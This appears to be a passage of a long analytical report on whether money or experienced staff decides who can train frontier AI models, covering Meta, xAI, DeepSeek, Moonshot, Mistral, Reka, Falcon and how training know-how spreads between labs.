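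| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 21 |

The September score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), which announced that Meta had reached the frontier. That score is for a version that only Meta's partners could use, and the public version scored 61. The October figures come from a short news item, Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

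The November score, from Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, is for the ordinary Muse Wonder, not the stronger Muse Wonder Full, so the 21-point gap overstates how far behind Meta was. Claude Fable 5.2 was also newer than the models Meta competed with in September.

The tests had changed too. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) added more tests with private questions, to stop developers from gaming the index. By November it had moved to a new version, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Raschka. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September and scores 37 on the new version.

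Meta's own research suggests why its earlier models might have fallen further behind on new tests, though a lower score on a harder test means little by itself. *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares two Meta models on the kinds of tasks the company targeted in post-training and on other, unfamiliar tasks. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. A company can therefore catch up on familiar tests through good post-training while its base model is still behind.

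Nine months after Meta set out to buy the skill it lacked, it had a respectable model, and after 14 months it was within a few points of the leaders on the tests of the time. Bell (2026) reported in October that Meta said it had caught up to the frontier. In August, an employee had told Axios that Meta still felt behind in both the performance and the development of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic also had stronger models that they had not released, so comparisons of public models understated their lead.

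Meta's improvement wasn't due only to its new researchers. The company also trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and replaced its management and training software in the same period. Some other developers reached similar scores with much less money. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 was level with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did.

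Meta's recovery shows that a rich company can make up for a lack of skill in about a year if experienced people will work for it. It doesn't show that Meta could have recovered without them, or that the next company could do the same, because Meta was hiring from a small group and a second company with the same plan would have had to outbid it.

### xAI's founders and their departure

xAI is a useful comparison because it started with skilled people and later lost many of them. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with 11 others, whose experience came from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as The Next Web (2026) recounts. The company had no code, chips or customers, but its founders had worked on large models before.

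xAI reached the frontier less than two and a half years after it was founded. It released its first model, Grok-1, before the end of 2023. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, in 122 days by its own account, and then doubled the cluster's size. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 73 on the Intelligence Index of the time, three points ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google.

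xAI seems to have needed a lot of compute to do so. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, though xAI has not published enough about its training to confirm this. If Epoch AI is right, xAI used more chips to make up for less refined training methods, which the estimates of Cottier and Greenblatt suggest a rich entrant can do.

The founders had started to leave by then. Kyle Kosic, who ran infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024. Fortune (2026) reported that half of the original 12, including Musk, were still there on February 11, 2026. Two founders, Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, had resigned within a day of each other. The Next Web reports that Ba left amid tensions over demands to improve the models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI a week earlier.

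By the end of March, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left xAI. Manuel Kroiss, who had led pretraining, was one of the last two to leave, according to Claw Times. Musk wrote that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

The models of the company now called SpaceXAI at first improved relative to those of its rivals, when they should have got worse if the company had depended on a handful of irreplaceable people. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) covers the model released in July, which scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3. A month later, Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the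 intelligence frontier* (2026).

The founders may still have been important. They were a small part of the technical staff, and the company kept their code, data and experimental results. Pretraining also takes months, so people who left in March may have planned much of the work behind a model released in July.

SpaceX had also found replacements. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was the first model the company trained with Cursor, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool. Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, also links the improvement to the start-up. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about four times what Meta invested in Scale. That price covered a popular product and its data as well as engineers, so it doesn't show what the engineers' skill alone cost. But as at Meta, the recovery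 followed a large purchase from outside the company.

It may not have lasted. Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would exceed all the models then available. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI:モデルの知能、性能、料金*, a Japanese-language page on the company's models, gives it 35 points on the new index, 30 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2 and nine fewer than Muse Wonder. (The Meta and SpaceXAI pages use slightly different versions of the index, but this is unlikely to account for such large gaps.) Losing the people who led pretraining may have had a delayed effect, but that is at most part of the explanation, because Meta also did much worse on the new index after spending the previous year hiring such people.

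A firmer conclusion from the company's first two years is that a rich newcomer with about a dozen experienced founders and enough chips could reach the frontier from nothing, without hiring away a whole pretraining team of 175 people.

### Apple, Microsoft and Amazon

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. The scores published that month show that the six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Meta and Zhipu. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were missing, although each is far richer than Moonshot or Zhipu. Google was missing too, and nobody thinks it lacks people who can train a large model, so a company can be absent for reasons other than a lack of skill.

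Apple had the money but did not spend much on chips. The New York Times reported that Apple's data centres had about 50,000 AI chips in early 2023, all more than five years old, and that its finance chief then cut back a plan to buy more. The company concentrated on small models that could run on a phone. It had a skilled team of about 100 people working on its models, but the team's leader, Ruoming Pang, left for Meta in July 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple may well have lacked skill by then, but since it never tried a frontier run with enough chips, its case doesn't show whether a lack of skill would have stopped it.

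Microsoft relied on models from OpenAI, in which it had invested about $13 billion. In March 2024 it hired most of the 70 or so staff of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own large models, for a new AI group, and paid Inflection about $650 million. The group released MAI-1-preview, the first large language model it had trained entirely by itself, 17 months later. Microsoft used about 15,000 H100s, roughly as many as Meta had used for Llama 3 405B, and the model ranked 13th on LMArena at launch.

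That is a poor return if Microsoft wanted the best model in the world, but it had reasons not to try that were unrelated to its engineers' skill. Mustafa Suleyman, who had moved from Inflection to lead the group, said in April 2025 that staying three to six months behind the frontier was cheaper. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also prevented it from pursuing the most advanced AI on its own.

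Amazon's Nova models, released at the end of 2024, have stayed behind the leading models, even though the company had data centres, its own AI chips and long experience with machine learning, and no agreement kept it from training large models. Earlier that year it had also hired the leaders of the start-up Adept and many of Adept's staff. Mihail Eric, who had worked on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, wrote in 2024 that the company had the talent and resources to lead, but that researchers waited weeks for access to data and separate teams worked on the same problems. This is one former employee's account of an earlier project, but it suggests that hiring skilled people is of limited use if the organisation hinders their work.

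Amazon also had less reason to build a frontier model after investing $8 billion in Anthropic, whose models it sells through its cloud service. Both Amazon and Microsoft could sensibly buy access to another company's skill instead of developing their own, so it is difficult to tell from their results whether they couldn't build a frontier model or had decided that it wasn't worth the money.

### A government that could pay for chips

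The United Arab Emirates tried to enter through the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by Abu Dhabi's government. In September 2023 the institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights that anyone could download. It trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. The paper on the Falcon models has only 14 authors.

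The engineers ran the cluster efficiently. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and about 7 million chip-hours. At the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, that implies utilisation of 48%, higher than Meta later achieved for Llama 3 405B on newer chips. So a rich government could find people to manage a run on thousands of chips in 2023, when such runs were much less common than they are now.

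Falcon 180B scored 68.7 on Hugging Face's ranking of open models at its release, only slightly above the 67.4 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained with less than a quarter of the compute. The comparison is partly unlucky for Falcon, because Mertens and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B did better than its size and developer would predict. A few points on a ranking can also hide larger differences in ability. Still, the result fits a team that is good at running computers but has a less efficient training recipe. Falcon 180B was not a full-scale attempt to match OpenAI, since it used perhaps a fifth of GPT-4's compute and the institute itself put it somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

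The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its Falcon 3 series, released in December 2024, had 10 billion weights. Several of the main Falcon researchers had come from LightOn, a French company. Three of them left in 2023 to found a start-up, Adaptive ML, so the Emirates lost some of the foreign expertise it had paid for. From late 2023 the country also needed American licences to import the most advanced Nvidia chips, which was a separate reason not to plan larger training runs.

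Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that most governments can control how they use AI models but cannot train frontier models at the pace of the leaders. They call talent an essential part of development and recommend that smaller countries pool their efforts. But their argument rests mostly on cost and chips. They report that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

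At those rates, a government would have had to spend 8 to 43 times as much in 2026 as in 2023 to keep its place relative to the leaders. Falcon 180B probably cost around $14 million in chip time, at $2 per chip-hour, so an equivalent effort three years later would cost about $110 million to $600 million. Abu Dhabi could afford that, but a less wealthy country might struggle to pay for its next run even if it had kept all its engineers.

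### Which claim the cases support

None of these cases establishes the strong claim that an actor with enough money, chips and data still cannot train a frontier model without the expertise. Llama 4 comes closest, because Meta had the money, chips and data and still failed. But Meta wasn't short of engineers with experience of large runs, and bad management explains part of the failure. None of the cases refutes the claim either. xAI and Meta both matched or came close to the best models of their time, using people who had learned the work at OpenAI, Google or another leading lab. Nobody has yet reached the frontier with a well-funded but inexperienced team, and nobody with enough chips seems to have seriously tried.

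The weak claim, that a lack of skill delays rich entrants or makes them use more chips, has better support. Meta's poor choices set it back about a year, even though it could pay almost any salary. Falcon 180B needed over four times the compute of Llama 2 70B for a slightly better score. xAI is another example if Epoch AI is right about its inefficiency.

Apple and Microsoft support neither claim, since Apple never bought enough chips and Microsoft's contract and strategy kept it behind. Amazon fits the weak claim a little better, but its stake in Anthropic gave it a good reason to settle for less than a frontier model of its own. A rich entrant can probably hire enough experienced people if it starts with a dozen good ones and gives them authority over the training run. A government would have to do the same with people who could leave for a private lab at any time.

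## How far have skilled teams got with less money?

If skill is scarcer than money, skilled teams should get close to the frontier cheaply, and investors should be eager to fund them. Several start-ups have tested both predictions since 2023. The most famous is DeepSeek. Its engineers were very good, but they had far more hardware than in the popular story, where a few young Chinese engineers matched OpenAI with hardly any.

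### Who works at DeepSeek

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used a public database of research publications to trace the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 people whose affiliations could be found, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, most of them for just a year. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers had hardly changed, at 53.5%, but only ten of the 31 people named on all seven papers had such careers.

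The database probably attributes to some of these people the records of others with the same name. It lists a few of them at a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although published accounts place his whole career in China. Such errors probably overstate the team's foreign experience.

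Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek's staff were beginners. DeepSeek's 31 core authors had a median of 501 citations in early 2025, compared with 338 for the people OpenAI credited on its reasoning model o1. But this compares DeepSeek's most established people with everyone on OpenAI's list, and the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was only 249. Citations are also a poor measure of the ability to keep a cluster running.

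DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3, which it released in December 2024. That is close to the 150 to 200 people who worked on pretraining for Gemini 3, although DeepSeek's count also includes everyone who worked on post-training.

### The hardware it already had

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang also founded and that used machine learning to trade. In 2021, two years before DeepSeek existed, High-Flyer started building a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a reported budget of 1 billion yuan (about $155 million at the time). Meta used a tenth as many chips to train OPT-175B that winter.

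High-Flyer's cluster cost about half as much as a standard one, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). The company bought a version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server and lacks Nvidia's fast connections between chips. Each chip did about 83% as much work as one in Nvidia's standard system, but each server cost only 60% as much. The cluster also used a simpler network, which needed 122 switches instead of 1,320.

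The engineers had to make up for the slower connections with software. They wrote a program that pools the chips' corrections on the servers' ordinary processors while the AI chips continue calculating. They also wrote their own file system, a scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, and tools that find faulty hardware. By the time DeepSeek started on language models, this work, funded by a hedge fund, had given its engineers some of the "ten-thousand-card experience" that Chinese recruiters now look for.

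DeepSeek trained V3 on a newer cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and most stories about DeepSeek's modest hardware rely on that number. DeepSeek's older A100 cluster had about one and a half times the total peak speed of those H800s and was presumably also available for experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek has not confirmed that figure, and many of the chips would have been slower models built for the Chinese market.

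DeepSeek had a skilled team and much less compute than OpenAI. But it also had a rich owner, so its example can't show what a skilled team could do with almost no money.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. That is a twelfth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Even so, in DeepSeek's own tests V3 beat every other open model and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released a few months earlier.

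DeepSeek's chips were no busier than Meta's. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, which implies utilisation of about 35% at the chips' standard 16-bit speed. The true figure is a little higher, because this estimate leaves out some calculations, but Meta reached 38% to 43%. So the saving came mostly from needing fewer calculations for a model of a given quality. Keeping utilisation that high was still an achievement, because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and such models need much more traffic between chips.

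To comply with American export rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the connections between H800 chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that DeepSeek's engineers therefore avoided tensor parallelism, which makes chips exchange data inside every layer. They relied on pipeline and expert parallelism instead, and wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that feeds data into the pipeline from both ends, so that chips can calculate on one portion while they send and receive another.

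*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's DualPipe keeps two copies of the weights in memory, and that other researchers later found a way to eliminate the second copy. DualPipe was good enough to train V3 but not optimal, and outsiders could improve it once DeepSeek had published it.

Another problem was that the router might send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise the model for uneven use of its experts, but training partly for balance instead of prediction makes the model worse. DeepSeek found a way to mostly avoid this. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, s, the software adds a correction, b, and the token goes to the experts with the highest s + b. After each training step, the software lowers b by a fixed amount for overloaded experts and raises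 it by the same amount for underused ones. The correction affects only which experts process the token, while the original score still determines how much each contributes to the result.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This saves memory and can double calculation speed, but it makes rounding errors larger. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this works for a model of this size. The training run had no irrecoverable loss spikes, and the team never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

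V3's final training run required no more than 2,048 chips, but the work needed people who understood the chips, the network and the model well enough to change all three together, and a company where they could do so. V3 was also cheap partly because its design built on an earlier model, V2, and DeepSeek had already paid for that research. The well-known $5.6 million cost of V3's training run excludes it.

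### Three to six months behind

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

The gap was similar in 2026. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April, it wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* that the model's reasoning trailed the best models by about three to six months. V4 did better than GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests but slightly worse than GPT-5.4. Pretraining the larger version on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3 needed but a quarter of what Meta had used for Llama 3 405B two years before.

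DeepSeek's estimated lag of a few months is short for a company with a fraction of OpenAI's compute. But DeepSeek based the estimate on public tests, and the leading companies have models they haven't released, so the real lag may be longer. In July 2026, six developers had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, including Moonshot and Zhipu but not DeepSeek.

### The money arrives

High-Flyer's money was enough until 2026, when DeepSeek first raised funds from outsiders. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that talks in April valued the company at nearly $10 billion, and that the round valued it at over $50 billion when it closed in June. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), about 40% of it from Liang.

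The terms of DeepSeek's funding round show how strong its bargaining position was. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, most investors got no votes and could not sell their shares for five years. Only a state-backed fund kept voting rights. Leodex's *DeepSeek closes $7.4B funding round with employee non-poaching clause* adds that investors had to promise not to hire DeepSeek's staff. Leodex is a minor news site, but the claim is plausible because Tencent, one of the investors, competes for the same engineers.

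DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors in a second round in October, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion), according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. State investors provided 27% of the money.

So capital did come to skill, and in enormous amounts. But DeepSeek wanted it mainly for chips. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) describes computing power as the central priority of the second round, and mentions a large data centre that DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia. Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also set out to at least double every department, including product management and administration. A company that could stay near the frontier on skill alone would have had little reason to raise $23 billion in five months. (It was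 not short of income either. The Information put its revenue at nearly $500 million a year in July.)

### Moonshot and the chips abroad

Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, got closer to the frontier than DeepSeek. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites tests in which K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one set of office tasks and came second to Claude Fable 5 on another.

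Moonshot's earlier models did less well outside standard tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played the board game Risk against each other with limited time per turn. Kimi was about as good as GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released 10 to 13 months before Kimi K2.6. This suggests a longer lag than standard tests do. But one game is a narrow measure, and the time limit favours fast models. In the same experiment, GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models.

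Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, about seven times what DeepSeek had charged for R1 at its launch. Its engineers had built a model people wanted, but within days of the release Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve more customers. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*, report that the company stopped taking new subscribers so that it could keep serving the existing ones.

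It is also unclear how much of K3 is Moonshot's own work. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), a White House official accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had rented 32 servers of banned chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 256 chips, too few to account for training a model of this size.

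In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to lengthen from six months to at least a year if it loses all access to overseas chips.

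This is about the closest anyone has come to describing an experiment in which a company keeps its skill and loses compute. Moonshot's engineers do not expect to make up for the lost compute through ingenuity. If the company's releases depend on how long the final training run takes, losing half the chips would double the wait. If they depend on the pace of research, Greenblatt's formula implies that Moonshot, with the same staff, would have to lose about 79% of its research compute before progress fell by half.

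A longer wait would also push Moonshot further from the frontier. If each new model is three months behind at release, then with a release every six months, Moonshot's best model is six months behind on average. With a release every year, it is nine months behind on average and fifteen months behind just before the next release.

The expectation comes from anonymous sources, and no one yet knows how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. The company may also adapt. Zhipu postponed its next flagship, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size. If that is true, skill can still replace some of the missing compute, at least for a while. But Moonshot does not seem to be relying on that. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia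 Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot was looking for more Nvidia chips to train a successor much larger than K3.

### Mistral's fast start

Mistral is the clearest example of how quickly experienced people can enter the field. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Llama at Meta. The three founded the company in Paris in spring 2023 and raised €105 million about four weeks later, before they had a product. In September they released a model with 7 billion weights that beat Meta's Llama 2 13B on all the tests they reported. In December they released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that matched or beat Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on most tests.

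By February 2024 Mistral had a larger model that, by the company's own figures, was second only to GPT-4 among models developers could pay to use. Mensch told The Wall Street Journal that it had cost less than €20 million to train. Meta, where two of Mistral's founders had trained, had no better model until it released the first Llama 3 models that April.

Mistral then fell behind. In July 2026 it was not among the six developers scoring above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, even though it had raised far more money by then, including €1.7 billion in September 2025. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, fewer than a fifth as many chips as Meta had used for Llama 3 405B.

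Lack of compute probably explains much of this, since Mistral's founders were still as skilled as before. But Mistral also had a good business selling smaller models to European companies and governments that wanted to run AI on their own machines. It may have decided, as Microsoft did for a while, that competing at the frontier was not worth the cost.

### Reka's rented clusters

Money affects both how many chips a company has and how reliable they are. Yi Tay, who trained large language models at Google before co-founding the start-up Reka, described the difference in reliability in a 2024 blog post, *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*. Reka had raised $58 million in 2023 and rented its chips from several providers.

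Tay was surprised by how much the clusters varied, even those from the same provider. Some were merely tolerable, while others failed every few hours because of bad cables or broken chips. Storage was sometimes so slow that it held up training, and the team had to move data and software from one cluster to another. He had seen nothing like this at Google, where other people looked after the machines.

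Reka also could not afford to test every setting at small scale and work up step by step, as Tay thought a team should. It made a few guesses based on experience and went straight to larger runs, which he called "Yolo" runs. He credited their success to the team's intuition. So experience replaced some of the compute that a richer company would have used for experiments.

Reka released its Core model in April 2024, 13 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Core scored 83.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, close to GPT-4's 86.4%. Reka had about 20 staff, and most of its chips had arrived only in December 2023. At its peak it had around 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s, so it too was well equipped compared with any university. Tay returned to Google DeepMind later in 2024.

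His account is useful because the team was clearly skilled. When an inexperienced team's run keeps failing, it is hard to tell whether the team or the cluster is to blame. At Reka, much of the trouble came from the clusters, and the engineers could at best work around it.

### Paying for founders

Some investors have paid for skill before seeing any product at all, and the sums are much larger than Mistral's first €105 million.

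Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. Three months later it had about ten employees and had raised $1 billion. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 with other well-known researchers, and in July it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, Tinker, released in October 2025, helps customers adjust open models that other companies trained. By the end of that year, neither Thinking Machines nor Safe Superintelligence had released a large model of its own.

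The money would have paid for a serious attempt at a frontier model. At $2 per chip-hour, $2 billion rents over 100,000 H100s for a year, several times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Both companies chose to do other research first, so they shouldn't be counted as failed attempts. They do show that a few people can raise billions on their reputation. Investors evidently believe that such skill is scarce, but that doesn't show the founders can build a frontier model.

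Thinking Machines also shows how risky such an investment is, because the company's main asset was its people, and larger companies could hire them without buying its shares. It lost four co-founders within a year. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng resigned in July 2026, saying she was exhausted, and two days later news came out that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

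DeepSeek has kept its staff better. All 31 researchers credited as core authors on its first five papers also appear on the next two, although DeepSeek sometimes credits staff who have already left. Its researchers may have had less to gain by leaving because DeepSeek already had its own chips and a record of successful models.

### What skill could not replace

Skill got these teams into the market quickly and often cheaply, and no rich entrant in the previous section did as well for the money. Mistral entered within months, DeepSeek used a small fraction of Meta's compute, and Moonshot came close to the best public models.

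But none of them overtook the leaders for long, and Epoch AI thinks that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't. A shortage of chips pushes such labs to try compute-saving methods that a company with a huge training run at stake might avoid as too risky. The leaders can then copy those methods, especially when the smaller lab publishes them, and use them on ten times as many chips. The smaller labs also can't skip the experiments, and Zhipu and MiniMax still spend much more compute on them than on their final runs. Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

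Counting only DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral would make it look easier to replace money with skill than it is, because successful teams are the easiest to find. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI had experienced researchers and released well-regarded models in 2023 and 2024, but it gave up pretraining very large models in early 2025 because it could not justify the cost. Other skilled teams must have stopped earlier or never found the money for a first run.

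## How does the skill spread from one developer to another?

Mistral's founders learned to train large models at Meta and DeepMind, and DeepSeek published most of the methods that made V3 cheap. Economists call this a spillover: one developer pays for knowledge, and others get it without paying the full price. A newcomer can hire people, read papers, use public software and open models, train on a rival's outputs, or simply learn that a rival has succeeded. The faster knowledge spreads, the less time a lack of skill holds a newcomer back.

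### People who change jobs

Chinese AI researchers also talk about training "recipes", and 智能涌现 describes how these move between companies with the people who know them. Know-how spread in a similar way in the early semiconductor industry, because patents could not capture everything a company knew about manufacturing. One complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million ($15 million), so an engineer who helps a new employer avoid one failed experiment saves it more than her salary.

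Zhou Chang led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, training models on data such as images and video as well as text. He moved to ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for around 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) a year. 智能涌现 credits him with quick progress that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's popular video generator. In 2026 Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot and worked mainly on K3's post-training for coding, which was one of Zhipu's strengths.

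Neither case proves that the recruit was decisive. ByteDance was pursuing many other core researchers at the time and had plenty of chips, so it might have made the same progress a little later without Zhou. But its management evidently thought experience mattered. In 2025 the company replaced the head of Seed, its AI research division, who had come from search, recommendations and advertising and had never trained a large model. His successor, Wu Yonghui, had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind, and ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading him to join.

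Some knowledge spreads before anyone changes jobs, when candidates tell interviewers how their current team works. 智能涌现 describes interviews as the most frequent source of technical leaks.

The best-known moves of 2026 were between companies already at or near the frontier. On June 17, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, said he was leaving Google for OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and his team back from his start-up, Character.AI (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). On June 19, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May (TMTPost, 2026, *三天内连失两位传奇*).

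Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, reports that Google's shares fell more than 5% on the first trading day after news of the two departures. He doubts that money was the main reason for either, and thinks Jumper must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Current and former staff also described Google DeepMind to him as bureaucratic and risk-averse.

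These moves may spread Google's knowledge, but they don't bring it to newcomers. Jumper is also known for work on proteins, so his move is weak evidence about who can pretrain a language model. Even if a newcomer hired someone like Shazeer, the details of the training recipe would go out of date within a year or two, although the ability to tell a harmless spike in the loss from a failing run should last longer.

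### Papers and public software

A paper can pass on a method almost completely if the method is a formula. One example is GRPO, which Epoch AI lists among DeepSeek's notable inventions. Reinforcement learning often uses a second model to estimate how well the first should do on each question, so that the software can tell whether an answer was better or worse than expected. GRPO does without the second model. The first model answers the same question several times, and the software gives each answer an advantage,

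A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is the reward for that answer. If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.7 and theirs is about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

Anyone can copy DeepSeek's formula in an afternoon, but it doesn't include the questions DeepSeek trained on, which take a lot of work to choose. Developers also choose to leave some details out of their papers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described the model, but OpenAI neither released nor explained its training software.

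Public software filled much of that gap. Nvidia first published Megatron-LM in September 2019 as the code for a language model with 8 billion weights, and later added the methods that Narayanan and colleagues describe. Meta used parts of it for OPT-175B, as did AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model of similar size. EleutherAI's volunteers used it for GPT-NeoX-20B, and BigScience, an open research project, used it for BLOOM.

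All of these developers except Meta also seem to have used DeepSpeed, a public library from Microsoft. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model keeps its own set of the training algorithm's running records. DeepSpeed can divide one set among all the copies. By ByteDance's rule that the records take six times as much memory as the weights, a model with 20 billion weights needs about 240 gigabytes for them. With 12 copies, each stores 20 gigabytes instead of 240. A team could save this memory even if nobody on it could have written the software.

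A graduate student at Brown University who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, said a high school student could do it with Megatron-LM's code and enough money. That was too optimistic for larger models. Sid Black, one of EleutherAI's main engineers, found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating and slow to work with, although he was glad to have them and said Megatron-LM was really fast.

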